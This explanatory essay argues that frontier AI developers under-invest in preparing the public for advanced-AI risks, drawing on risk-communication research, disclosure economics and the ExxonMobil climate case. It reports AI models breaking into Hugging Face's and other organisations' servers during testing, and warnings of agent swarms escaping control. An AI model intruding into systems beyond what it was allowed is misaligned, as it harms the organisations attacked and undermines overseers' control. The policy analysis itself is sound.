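# Why AI developers may under-invest in preparing the public for advanced-AI risks, and who else can do it

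## What it means to prepare the public for AI risks

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. Their newest models can answer questions and also work as agents, where a person gives the model a goal and it takes a long series of steps on a computer, often with nobody watching each one. Since 2023 the heads of several of these companies have said publicly that AI could do enormous harm. People disagree about whether the companies also help ordinary people prepare for that harm.

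Advanced-AI risks are the large-scale harms that highly capable AI could cause. Criminals or governments could use a model to attack computer networks or build weapons. A model could act in ways its operators did not intend and cannot stop. Employers could automate jobs faster than workers can find new ones. A few companies or states could gain power that nobody else can check.

The evidence for these harms is uneven. AI-assisted cyberattacks have already happened. Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI against about 30 companies and government agencies, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC7. The story's reporter, Alex Veiga, wrote that no one knows whether AI could one day cause the downfall of civilisation.

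### Why developers learn of the risks first

Developers can see risks early because they hold unreleased models, test results and records of incidents. They usually have a new model for some time before customers can use it. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its systems had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. It attributed the intrusion to a combination of models, including an "even more capable" one that was still in internal testing, so no customer could have tried it and drawn conclusions from it.

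Developers also test their models for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and they can largely decide how much of the results to publish. Because most customers use the models through the developer's own servers, the developer can also see misuse that the victim of an attack may never connect with AI.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how large the various risks are.

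This head start covers only part of what people need to know. A developer may know that its model can find flaws in the software that hospitals use. It probably does not know how long a particular hospital can treat patients using paper records, but the hospital's managers do. A company attacked by an AI agent may even notice the attack before the agent's developer does.

### Warning, disclosure and preparedness

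Warning people means telling them that a harm may come. Disclosure means publishing specific information about a model, a test or an incident that others can check. Public preparedness is a condition of the public, not something a company issues. It is the extent to which ordinary people know what may happen, what they can do and whom to believe, and can take part in deciding which risks to accept.

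Two events of 2026 show the difference between warning and disclosure. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Readers had no way to check this warning. In late August, OpenAI had published a post-mortem of the Hugging Face break-in, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published partial analyses, according to the newsletter *AI 183 Pre Post Mortem*. Specialists could examine and dispute these disclosures, but a nurse or shopkeeper who heard about them would not have known what to do differently. Preparation can also happen without either a warning or a disclosure. A hospital that practises working without computers is better prepared for an AI-enabled attack even if nobody on the ward has thought about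 AI.

The four-part breakdown of preparedness is a working one, not an established scale. It does, however, follow research on risk communication, the practice and study of informing people about a hazard so that they can judge it and act. The US National Academy of Sciences defined the field as "an interactive process of exchange of information and opinion", which already rules out the picture of an expert who talks while the public listens. *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a guide for organisations that work on existential risk, gives four functions of such communication, and each has a counterpart in the breakdown:

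- The "enlightenment" function is to foster understanding of a risk. Its counterpart is knowing what may happen.
- The behavioural function is to get people to act in ways that reduce the risk. Its counterpart is knowing what one can do.
- The trust function is to build the credibility of the institutions that handle the risk. Its counterpart is knowing whom to believe.
- The participative function is to provide procedures for dialogue and for democratic planning. Its counterpart is having a say in which risks society accepts.

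Institutions' goals and the public's needs differ most on trust. An institution that wants credibility counts a rise in public trust as a success, but the public needs to be able to judge whom to trust, and sometimes that means trusting a company less.

Information alone cannot resolve every conflict over a risk. The sociologist Ortwin Renn, whose scheme the guide reproduces, separated three levels of conflict. Where people disagree about technical matters, information can help. Where they doubt the experience or honesty of whoever manages the risk, they need dialogue and a record of performance that meets their expectations. Where they disagree about values, more data will not settle the dispute, and the people affected need a fair part in the decision. AI risk involves all three levels at once, because people can ask how likely a model is to help an attacker, whether its developer is honest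 about that, and whether anyone should build such a model.

Researchers also attach great weight to whether people can act on a message. Washington State University's *Public Sensemaking of Risk and Threat*, a training resource that uses job loss through automation as its example, advises communicators to always present a problem together with the response to it. This advice rests on self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can carry out an action that protects them. The guide also cautions that a vaccination campaign cannot change the behaviour of people who cannot afford the vaccine, and may shift the blame onto them. The problem is especially hard for the loss of human control over AI, because individuals cannot protect themselves against it on their own. They can act only politically and collectively, so the last part of preparedness matters most for this risk.

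### An attack that shuts a hospital

A cyberattack is an easier case, because a household can do something about it. Suppose attackers use an AI model to find a flaw in software that many organisations use, and write the code that exploits it. A city's main hospital loses access to patient records and sends ambulances elsewhere. The attack also spreads to a payment processor, and card terminals stop working across the region.

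The scenario is hypothetical, but failures that broad have happened. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, with no attacker or AI involved. *AI Horizon Scanning* (2024), a white paper in a series from the standards body IEEE-SA, reviews the event to illustrate what AI-induced incidents might do to critical infrastructure.

Now suppose that, a month before the attack, a family in that city read a headline in which the head of an AI company warned of catastrophic cyberattacks within a year. It was useful for them to learn that such an attack was possible and that a well-informed person took it seriously. But they did not learn which services tend to fail together, whether an outage would last hours or weeks, or how much AI had changed the odds of an attack. The developer could have helped with the last question, but the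 family would have needed the hospital, the bank or an emergency-planning office for the others.

They could have kept some cash at home, written down each person's medicines, doses and allergies, and found out where the next-nearest emergency department was. They could also have asked a pharmacist whether it made sense to keep a few extra days' supply of an essential drug. These modest steps take little money or effort and would help just as much in a storm or an ordinary power cut. That is a reason to tell people about them, since the advice does no harm if the AI attack never comes. But a local emergency planner can give the same advice without knowing anything about AI, which raises doubt about the developer's role.

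Once the attack begins, the family has to decide whom to believe. They receive messages, supposedly from their bank, asking them to confirm an account number. A rumour spreads that the hospital has closed for good. The family can judge these claims far better if they have already decided to trust the phone number on the back of their bank card and the city's emergency channel than if they start looking for reliable sources during the outage.

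The risk-communication scholar Vincent Covello counts perceived competence, objectivity and fairness among the components of trust. A frontier developer scores well on competence, but its objectivity is open to question because the attackers may have used its product. The guide compares this to a lung-cancer campaign funded by tobacco money. Amodei has called the public's distrust of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust". In remarks that Willison (2026) quoted in August, he doubted that an upbeat marketing campaign would restore trust and said that most people find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive.

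The family's chance to have a say comes earliest, and headlines are least likely to mention it. Long before the attack, a developer decided to release a model that could find such flaws and chose its safeguards, the hospital chose to depend on one supplier, and legislators chose whether to make either of them pay for the damage. Ingar Palmlund's work on climate risk, which the guide also draws on, distinguishes "risk generators", "risk bearers" and "risk arbiters", meaning governments and their agencies. The patients and shoppers in the example are risk bearers. Unless someone has told them that these decisions are open and where they are debated, they hear of the risk only after others have accepted it on their behalf.

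### From the 2023 statement to the warnings of September 2026

The best-known warning about AI is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. According to the statement, reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Microsoft executives also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

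The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. In the preamble, reproduced in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they said that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that they wanted to open up discussion. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). The statement did what its organisers intended, and on the definitions above it was a pure warning. It gave no mechanism, date or test result, and the only action it called for would have to come from governments and institutions.

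*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper written with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, argues that messages about extinction have failed because they have not led to sustained public mobilisation. But mobilisation is a narrower aim than preparedness. A movement that demands regulation gives people more of a say, but its members may still not know what to do when card payments stop working.

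The employees' letter of June 2024 dealt almost entirely with how information could get out of AI companies, and did not cover what the public would then do with it. By TIME's count, eleven of its thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI staff, and six were anonymous. The signatories wrote that companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew with governments and none to share it with civil society, and that broad confidentiality agreements kept staff from speaking out. They asked the companies to drop any agreement that barred criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked the companies to support a culture of open criticism and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed.

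Meanwhile, public attention faded. Noah Wilson wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources) that major media had mostly stopped covering existential risk in the years after the 2023 statement, and that even big AI news had led to little coverage of safety.

In July 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic revealed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. Leong (2026), in *What should the EA community be doing now*, thought that the Hugging Face break-in had opened up public debate, but warned that the opening might not last. A commenter, Toby Tremlett, replied that the break-in was the first AI development Tremlett's mother had heard of. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that news of an incident can travel beyond specialists without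 a planned campaign.

In September two former Anthropic safety researchers said publicly that AI's possible threats to human existence were getting too little attention. Days later, on 12 September, Amodei warned about swarms of agents and called on the industry to slow down. Altman wrote the same weekend that the pace of development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". According to ABC7, Amodei also set out a plan for companies and governments to keep AI models in line with the commands and values of responsible people. The plan included no task for households.

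### Where the views part

Some people who work on AI safety complain that developers rarely address the broader public, and that even their risk reports are written for regulators, business partners and governments. If they are right, the cause might be neglect, which criticism could correct, or the economics of the business, in which case criticism will change little.

Others think the complaint is misdirected. Company heads now warn about AI risks more loudly than most politicians do, and some observers suspect they benefit from doing so. The forum post *Trust is Gone* remarks that talk of existential risk from Anthropic and OpenAI can look to the public like marketing for investors. If people see it that way, more warnings from these companies could make matters worse, and someone else should give them instead.

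There is also a factual dispute about how much frankness harms a developer. One that speaks frankly about its own models may lose ground to rivals, frighten investors or anger politicians, or it may suffer very little harm. Each side also tends to assume that people who know more about AI risks end up better prepared for them, and the whole argument depends on this assumption. If it is wrong, journalists, academics, civil-society groups and governments, like developers, will need to offer more than information.

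## The case that developers under-invest

A developer under-invests in preparing the public if spending another dollar on the task would bring society more than a dollar in benefits, but the developer doesn't spend it. People who accuse developers of this start from who gets to hear about the risks, and rarely make the case in economic terms.

### Whom the developers address

The critics accept that frontier developers learn of the risks first, but complain that the companies nearly always talk more about what their models can do than about what could go wrong. They say that when a company does discuss a risk, it does so to satisfy regulators, show partners and investors that it is open, and stay on good terms with the government. The critics call this "strategic risk communication" and give OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in as their example.

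Such communication can be accurate. The complaint is that nobody writes material to help ordinary people cope, and stronger warnings would not address that.

The critics offer little evidence. They provide no count of company statements, and they invite doubters to ask five acquaintances what they know about the Hugging Face incident, a test that would measure awareness rather than preparedness.

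The critics also claim that developers will take public preparedness seriously only when outsiders push them. They cite the history of AI safety and governance. Outsiders put money, staff and institutions into those subjects over some years, and the critics think companies engage with them more as a result, while conceding that companies might have done some of this work anyway. Nobody has built a comparable field around telling the public about AI risks, so the critics want applied research on the subject and watchdog organisations to monitor what companies communicate.

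The economic argument is hard to test because nobody can observe the same companies without competitive pressure. The companies' history also complicates it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recalls that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity, and that OpenAI grew out of a similar ideal combined with distrust of DeepMind. The founders therefore had some concern for the public from the start, but their ideals may not hold when a company sets its budget as a rival prepares to launch a product, which is the situation the economic argument describes.

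### A prepared public as a public good

Economists call something a public good if it benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. Each potential funder tends to spend too little on it, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

Preparedness largely fits this description. Suppose that, before the hospital attack described earlier, an AI developer had paid for a campaign that taught the city's residents to keep a list of their medicines and to call the bank on the number printed on their card. The families, the hospital and the bank would all have gained, but the developer could not have charged them for it. It also could not have charged rival AI companies, which would have gained because a city that copes well is less likely to demand a ban on their products.

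Some preparation, such as keeping cash at home, benefits the household that does it. But the knowledge that prompts such steps spreads freely, and the benefits of political preparedness are shared almost entirely by the public. Häggström argues that society could legitimately consent to the risks of advanced AI only through elections centred on those risks, with voters who understand them. One more well-informed voter hardly changes an election, so neither the voter nor a company has much reason to pay for that voter's education.

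The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly argues that companies have less incentive to invest in safety measures when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and that many AI harms fall on third parties. Extending this argument to public preparedness is an inference, but the problem should be worse there, because a developer can sell customers a safer model at a higher price and has no similar way to sell public preparedness.

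Suppose a national campaign about AI-enabled outages and fraud costs $50m and brings society $1bn in benefits. Anyone who counted everybody's gains would run it, because society would end up $950m ahead.

Now suppose there are five developers and one considers paying for the whole campaign. It would capture $50m of the benefit, perhaps through fewer lawsuits and milder legislation after an attack, which would exactly cover the cost. But the warnings would carry the company's name, and some customers would move to the four rivals that had kept quiet. If this cost the company $65m in profit, it would end up $65m worse off (50 − 50 − 65) and would have good reason to refuse.

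If all five developers run the campaign together, each pays $10m and still captures $50m. None loses customers to a rival that stayed silent, so each gains $40m. Each is $105m better off than if it had acted alone, with $65m from keeping its customers and $40m from sharing the cost.

The joint campaign fails if the warnings make people warier of AI in general. If demand falls for every developer's products and each loses, say, $65m in profit, each ends up $25m worse off (50 − 10 − 65). Bringing in more companies cannot help, since all five have already joined. Society would still be $625m better off, even if the whole $325m of lost profit counts as a loss to society. When warnings reduce demand this much, only a legal duty or an outsider with no AI products to sell will get the campaign made.

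| Who runs the campaign | Benefit each payer captures | Cost to each | Profit each loses | Net result for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, with four silent rivals | $50m | $50m | $65m | −$65m |
| Five developers together | $50m | $10m | none | +$40m |
| Five developers together, with less demand for all AI | $50m | $10m | $65m | −$25m |

### What each assumption does

This is a public-good problem because the lone developer captures only 5% of the benefit. It would need to capture $115m to break even despite losing customers. Liability law could raise its share. If courts made developers pay for the damage their models do, every loss the campaign prevented would save them money.

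The lone developer would break even on the campaign if it did not lose $65m to rivals. That loss assumes customers will take a warning about AI as a warning about the company that gives it, but they might take it as a sign of honesty. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers who disclose how they use their models internally, and with what safeguards, can earn more trust than those who reveal nothing. If candour brought the lone developer $65m of new business instead, the developer would gain $65m from the campaign and need no partners. How rivals, investors and politicians respond to candour is an empirical question that the example cannot settle.

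The plan for a profitable joint campaign also relies on everyone keeping to the bargain. Suppose one developer drops out and the other four carry on. The one that leaves still captures its $50m, pays nothing and may pick up some of the others' customers, so it makes at least $50m instead of $40m. Each of the five can reason this way, and if they all do, nobody runs the campaign. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would do better by cooperating. Writing about the race to build advanced AI, Häggström compares AI companies' conduct to always defecting in such games. He blames short-term market incentives and the thought that someone else will build advanced AI anyway.

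The companies might be able to enforce the bargain by watching for defectors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. An advertising campaign is far easier to observe than a secret AI system, so the bargain would be easier to police than a slowdown. But a rival could pay its share and still leave its most worrying test results out of the material, and the others might never find out. Competition law could also be an obstacle, since regulators tend to be suspicious when competitors agree on what to tell customers.

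Who should act depends most on how much demand for all AI falls. A voluntary agreement among developers is worth making only if the fall costs each company less than $40m. That cost may be negative, because people who know how to recognise a cloned voice or recover from a fraud may be more willing to use AI.

Finally, the $1bn benefit assumes that the campaign works. If people ignore it, or worry more without doing anything differently, the benefit may be zero, in which case a company that declines to pay is not under-investing. A large benefit also does not show that a developer should run the campaign. An emergency-planning agency could spend the same $50m without losing AI customers. It would need the developer's knowledge of what the models can do, but sharing that knowledge would cost much less than running a national campaign.

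### What formal models add

Economists and computer scientists have modeled the same forces more carefully, though they study spending on safety rather than on preparing the public. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* calls competitive under-investment in safety a "familiar" mechanism. It cites earlier work, including a 2016 paper by Armstrong and colleagues that showed how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

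Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, more closely models how the industry sells its products. In this game-theoretic model, one upstream company provides a language model, and several downstream firms compete to sell services built on it. The upstream company may invest too little in safety because the downstream firms and their customers keep part of the value it creates. In practice, the upstream company is often a frontier developer.

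Tsoy also finds that competition generally makes the downstream firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, presumably because a firm can win customers from its rivals by offering a safer service. This weakens any simple claim that competitive markets under-invest in safety. The finding is less reassuring about preparing the public, because a campaign for the whole city gives people no reason to choose one seller over another.

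### Why silence might give a company away

According to an argument economists call unravelling, companies will disclose what they know even if nobody forces them to. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the theory, whose best-known versions are Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981).

Imagine five companies whose models score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a safety test that everyone accepts. Each company knows its own score, and buyers know only the range. If all five keep quiet, buyers treat each model as a 50, the average. The company with 90 can do better than that by publishing its score, so it does. The average of the four silent companies is now 40, so the company with 70 publishes too. That brings the average of the rest down to 30, so the company with 50 publishes, and then the company with 30. Only the worst company is left, and buyers can infer from its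 silence that it scored 10.

This result depends on strong assumptions, and Dranove and Jin report that voluntary disclosure is incomplete in many real markets. Restaurants, for example, have not usually shown customers their hygiene reports until regulation required it. If the result did hold for the AI market, the public would not need disclosure laws, because developers would publish their test results and buyers would assume that any missing results were bad.

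**Disclosure has a cost.** If publishing a score costs a company the equivalent of 15 points of reputation, the company that scored 50 still publishes, because buyers would otherwise assume it scored 30. The company that scored 30 stays silent, because publishing would raise its standing by only 10 points. Buyers cannot tell it apart from the company that scored 10, which also stays silent. Grossman and Hart (1980) and Jovanovic (1982) derived this pattern, in which only sellers above some quality threshold disclose.

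Besides paying for tests, an AI developer that frankly describes a danger takes a legal risk, because the description could later be used as evidence in a lawsuit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants at a workshop on AI risk modelling suggested legal safe harbours for companies that report risks. Without such protection, companies may have strong reasons to suppress information that would make everyone more aware of the risks. The participants also recognised that overly detailed disclosures could help people misuse AI. A developer that withholds instructions for an attack is protecting the public, not under-investing in preparing it. But a general account of what the attack could do, and how to recover from it, rarely carries the same danger.

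Dranove and Jin mention another reason for sellers to withhold results, and it probably applies to AI. A seller with good results today may not publish them because it expects that it would then have to publish next year's, which may be worse. Frontier developers release new models often, and a more capable model may well have more alarming test results than the last.

**Outsiders cannot verify many of the important risks.** The unravelling argument assumes that a company can prove its score. A developer can let outsiders repeat a test of whether its model finds flaws in hospital software, but it cannot prove that the chance of its model causing a catastrophe is 1% rather than 10%. A careless company can publish the 1% figure as easily as a careful one, so buyers learn little from it. A company that honestly publishes 10% may look more dangerous than its competitors.

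Sometimes a developer does not know how risky its own model is. *Certification Design with Common Values* explains Dye's 1985 finding that disclosure stays partial if some sellers are uninformed, because sellers with bad results can hide among those that have none. If a developer publishes nothing about whether its model helps people make biological weapons, outsiders cannot tell whether the model did alarmingly well on the test or was never tested. Dranove and Jin cite work showing that a duty to publish can lead sellers to gather less information, as when a drug company limits its studies of side effects because it would have to reveal the findings. Lawmakers who require developers to disclose AI risks may therefore also need to require them to test for those risks.

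**Buyers may not be suspicious of silence.** Unravelling works only if people become suspicious when a company keeps quiet. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which a sender chose whether to reveal private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence, at least without repeated feedback about what it had concealed.

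That last condition is unlikely to be met for advanced-AI risks. Someone who often eats at restaurants that hide their hygiene reports may learn from a few bad meals, but people can't learn how to judge AI companies' announcements by living through repeated catastrophes. Most chatbot users have probably never looked for a safety report, so they could not notice that a section was missing. Large business customers and regulators are more likely to notice, which fits the critics' observation that companies write about risk mainly for them.

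**The whole product class may share the risk.** A disclosure may teach buyers that every product is worse than they thought. Unravelling doesn't account for this, because it assumes that buyers already know how good and bad the products can be and only need to find out which company sells which. Dranove and Jin use this effect to explain why all cigarette makers, even those whose cigarettes were less harmful, were reluctant to reveal the long-term harm of smoking. A company that proved its brand somewhat safer would have reminded customers that smoking was dangerous, and some would have quit instead of switching. The same thing happens in the invented example where demand for all AI falls.

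How much this effect matters for AI depends on the risk. If one company's model leaks private data and a rival's does not, the rival can gain by pointing it out. But if no company knows how to keep control of a much more capable model, a company that is frank about this risk has no safe product to offer instead.

Even if all these conditions hold, unravelling depends on what buyers want to know, and buyers are often not the people at risk. The patients in the blacked-out hospital may never have paid for an AI product. A security firm would value a model's ability to find software flaws, which the patients would see as a danger. The developer might then advertise that ability very quickly without telling the patients anything useful.

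The theory therefore predicts that developers will still publish results that flatter them, that outsiders can check and that important customers ask about. It also predicts that they will publish less about dangers that are hard to measure, common to all developers and borne by bystanders. Frontier AI laws in the European Union, California and New York change this somewhat by requiring some disclosure to regulators or the public.

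### The ExxonMobil precedent

The economic arguments would be stronger if a company had understood a widely shared danger and left the public badly informed, and climate change is the obvious place to look for an example. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the world's largest companies, compares corporate reporting on AI risks to climate reporting before common frameworks existed, because it is voluntary and scattered and gives companies few incentives to consider harms that fall on the public.

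For *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by the oil company's scientists and found 16 projections of future temperatures, dating from 1977 to 2003. They compared each projection with observed temperatures up to 2019, or up to the projection's final year if that was earlier. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the measure. On average, the company's scientists predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, while the average from independent academic and government models was 0.19°C.

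In public, Exxon's leaders questioned the reliability of climate models. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the climate would differ between carbon dioxide levels of 600 and 450 parts per million, because "the models simply are not that good". Exxon's own 1982 projection implied a difference of 1.3°C between those levels.

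ExxonMobil also kept quiet about some of what it knew. Its scientists had estimated how much carbon dioxide the world could still emit while keeping warming below 2°C, which implied that some oil and gas would have to stay in the ground. Supran and colleagues know of no time when the company warned investors, consumers or the public about that limit. For the argument about AI developers, this silence is probably a closer parallel than the company's denials.

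Two of the three researchers disclose in the paper that they had given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported divestment campaigns. ExxonMobil and its defenders have disputed claims that the company foresaw global warming and misled the public about it. Critics can recheck the comparison using the published documents and temperature records it is based on, so the researchers' affiliations matter less for the numbers than for how readers interpret the company's motives.

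The ExxonMobil case shows that a company can understand a danger as well as independent scientists do and still mislead the public for decades. It cannot show how often this happens, since people study the company because of what it did. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the oil and tobacco industries as precedents but warns against assuming that AI companies have the same motives or will follow the same path. It notes that many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety frameworks, but that it is too early to know whether their conduct matches their declarations.

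The analogy with ExxonMobil is weakest on denial. ExxonMobil's leaders cast doubt on a danger that their own scientists had measured, whereas the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly described dangers that nobody has measured, and some outside experts think they exaggerate. An AI company may well hold worrying unpublished test results, but it is unlikely to have a reliable year-by-year forecast of harm like Exxon's 1982 graph. Critics therefore have to ask for particular test results and incident records, and for help in turning these into advice, rather than for a forecast.

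The AI case also differs from ExxonMobil's in how much outsiders knew, and on this point it looks worse. Five of the twelve documents that contained ExxonMobil's projections were peer-reviewed papers, and government and university scientists had reached the same conclusions on their own, so a newspaper editor in 1985 could find out how much the planet was expected to warm without Exxon's help. Before the Hugging Face break-in, no university could have told an editor what OpenAI's unreleased model was able to do.

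## The views that developers warn enough, warn for gain, or should not be the messenger

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike ExxonMobil's leaders, warn about their own product, and some people conclude that AI developers already do more than their share to warn the public. Others agree that the companies warn prominently, but think they do it for gain, exaggerate the dangers, or should leave the warnings to someone else. Each view implies something about how developers will behave, so their conduct can help decide between the views.

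### Warning at the company's own expense

The best evidence that developers warn more than self-interest requires is a series of essays that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, set out to map the risks and begin a plan for defeating them. Amodei let reporters read it in advance, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported his warning of civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's CEO just warned everyone that the next big AI risk* highlighted an admission that sellers rarely make, that AI companies themselves are "the next tier of risk" because they could use their products to manipulate enormous numbers of people.

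In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June), Amodei rejected the idea, popular in the industry, that AI needs "better marketing". He wrote that people worry about AI because the risks are real, that he has a duty to be open about them, and that public concern in response is "democratic accountability working as it should". He also asked for rules that would bind his own company. Outside testers would check every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

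In the June essay, he also says he keeps talking about job losses to give policymakers and employers time to adapt. He suggests insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs, grants for retraining and tax incentives for firms that avoid layoffs. These measures would prepare people for job losses in practical ways, but workers would have to wait for a legislature to adopt them.

The essay that drew the most attention was *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, in which Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was the Hugging Face break-in, which he thought a more capable swarm of agents could have turned into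 a catastrophe. He urged every developer to act as if the incident had been its own, since milder ones had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuing access that an employee has. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
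2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need help from governments, including an exemption from antitrust law, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion article on the essay.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The same article describes four levels of possible agreement with China, which rise from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

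Amodei did not ask companies to stop training models. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had. Now, he wrote, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger and would give society more time to deliberate about how to use the technology. The extra time would help people have a say if someone told them what the choices were.

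Altman promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Musk also endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he did not expect research itself to slow, and that he suggested companies could withhold new capabilities from public release. Withholding them might make the public safer but less informed, because more of the most capable models would exist only inside the companies.

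Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, another insider, has spoken in a similar way to Amodei. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as saying that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

If these people mean what they say, their companies should keep warning when it hurts them, support rules that restrict them, and report their own failures. Anthropic's record fits this in part. It backed California's 2025 transparency law when no other major AI company publicly did, and it disclosed break-ins by its own models. In November, Amodei claimed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He also reported that it had begun working with embedded evaluators.

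That claim comes from the person with the most reason to make it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes does not. In February, for example, the company revised its internal guidelines to separate what it will refuse to do even if other companies do it from what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but will not give up alone.

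Even a perfect record would show only that a company warns and discloses. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always put a substantial fraction of its effort into studying the risks, addressing them, and informing the public about them. In the online essay, the word "informing" links to a redacted risk report, a disclosure for specialists.

### Warnings that serve the company

Critics of the companies see the same essays as a way to win favourable laws. In October 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's chief adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when rules that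 should restrain an industry end up serving it. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

This could work through compliance costs. Suppose a compulsory safety audit costs $20m. That is 0.04% of annual revenue for a developer with $50bn, but 40% for a start-up with $50m. The large developer could sincerely support the law and still gain from it, because the start-up would give up. The French AI researcher Yann LeCun has made arguments similar to Sacks's. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, said the leading companies were building "a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times.

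Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone, and he compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine. The June proposal has such a threshold, covering only models that take a very large amount of computing power to train. The threshold addresses the complaint about small start-ups, but not the worry about a mid-sized rival just above it.

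Sacks renewed his criticism the day after Amodei's September essay. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces a long post in which he told the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He wrote that slowing down would earn them goodwill, but that if they demanded their preferred regulations first, everyone would know they had wanted regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop".

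The challenge is fair, but it is a poor test of motives. In the same post, Sacks gave two commercial reasons for slowing down: developers could face huge product-liability claims after a cyberattack, and customers dislike unpredictable models. He can therefore attribute a slowdown to good business and a refusal to regulatory capture. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models later that month, but the pause gives outsiders little evidence of its motives. Sacks also has interests of his own, since his past investments include SpaceX, whose AI business competes with both companies.

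The capture charge also doesn't depend on anyone lying. The Tech Policy Press columnist Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere, but objects that all of his proposals would benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He points out that bank supervisors have power because governments impose them on banks, whereas embedded evaluators would sit at a desk that the developer provides. If they earned a fifth of what the engineers around them did, he argues, they would eventually apply for jobs there. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, told the Associated Press that the companies were not asking for more oversight from the centre and wanted to choose their own evaluators.

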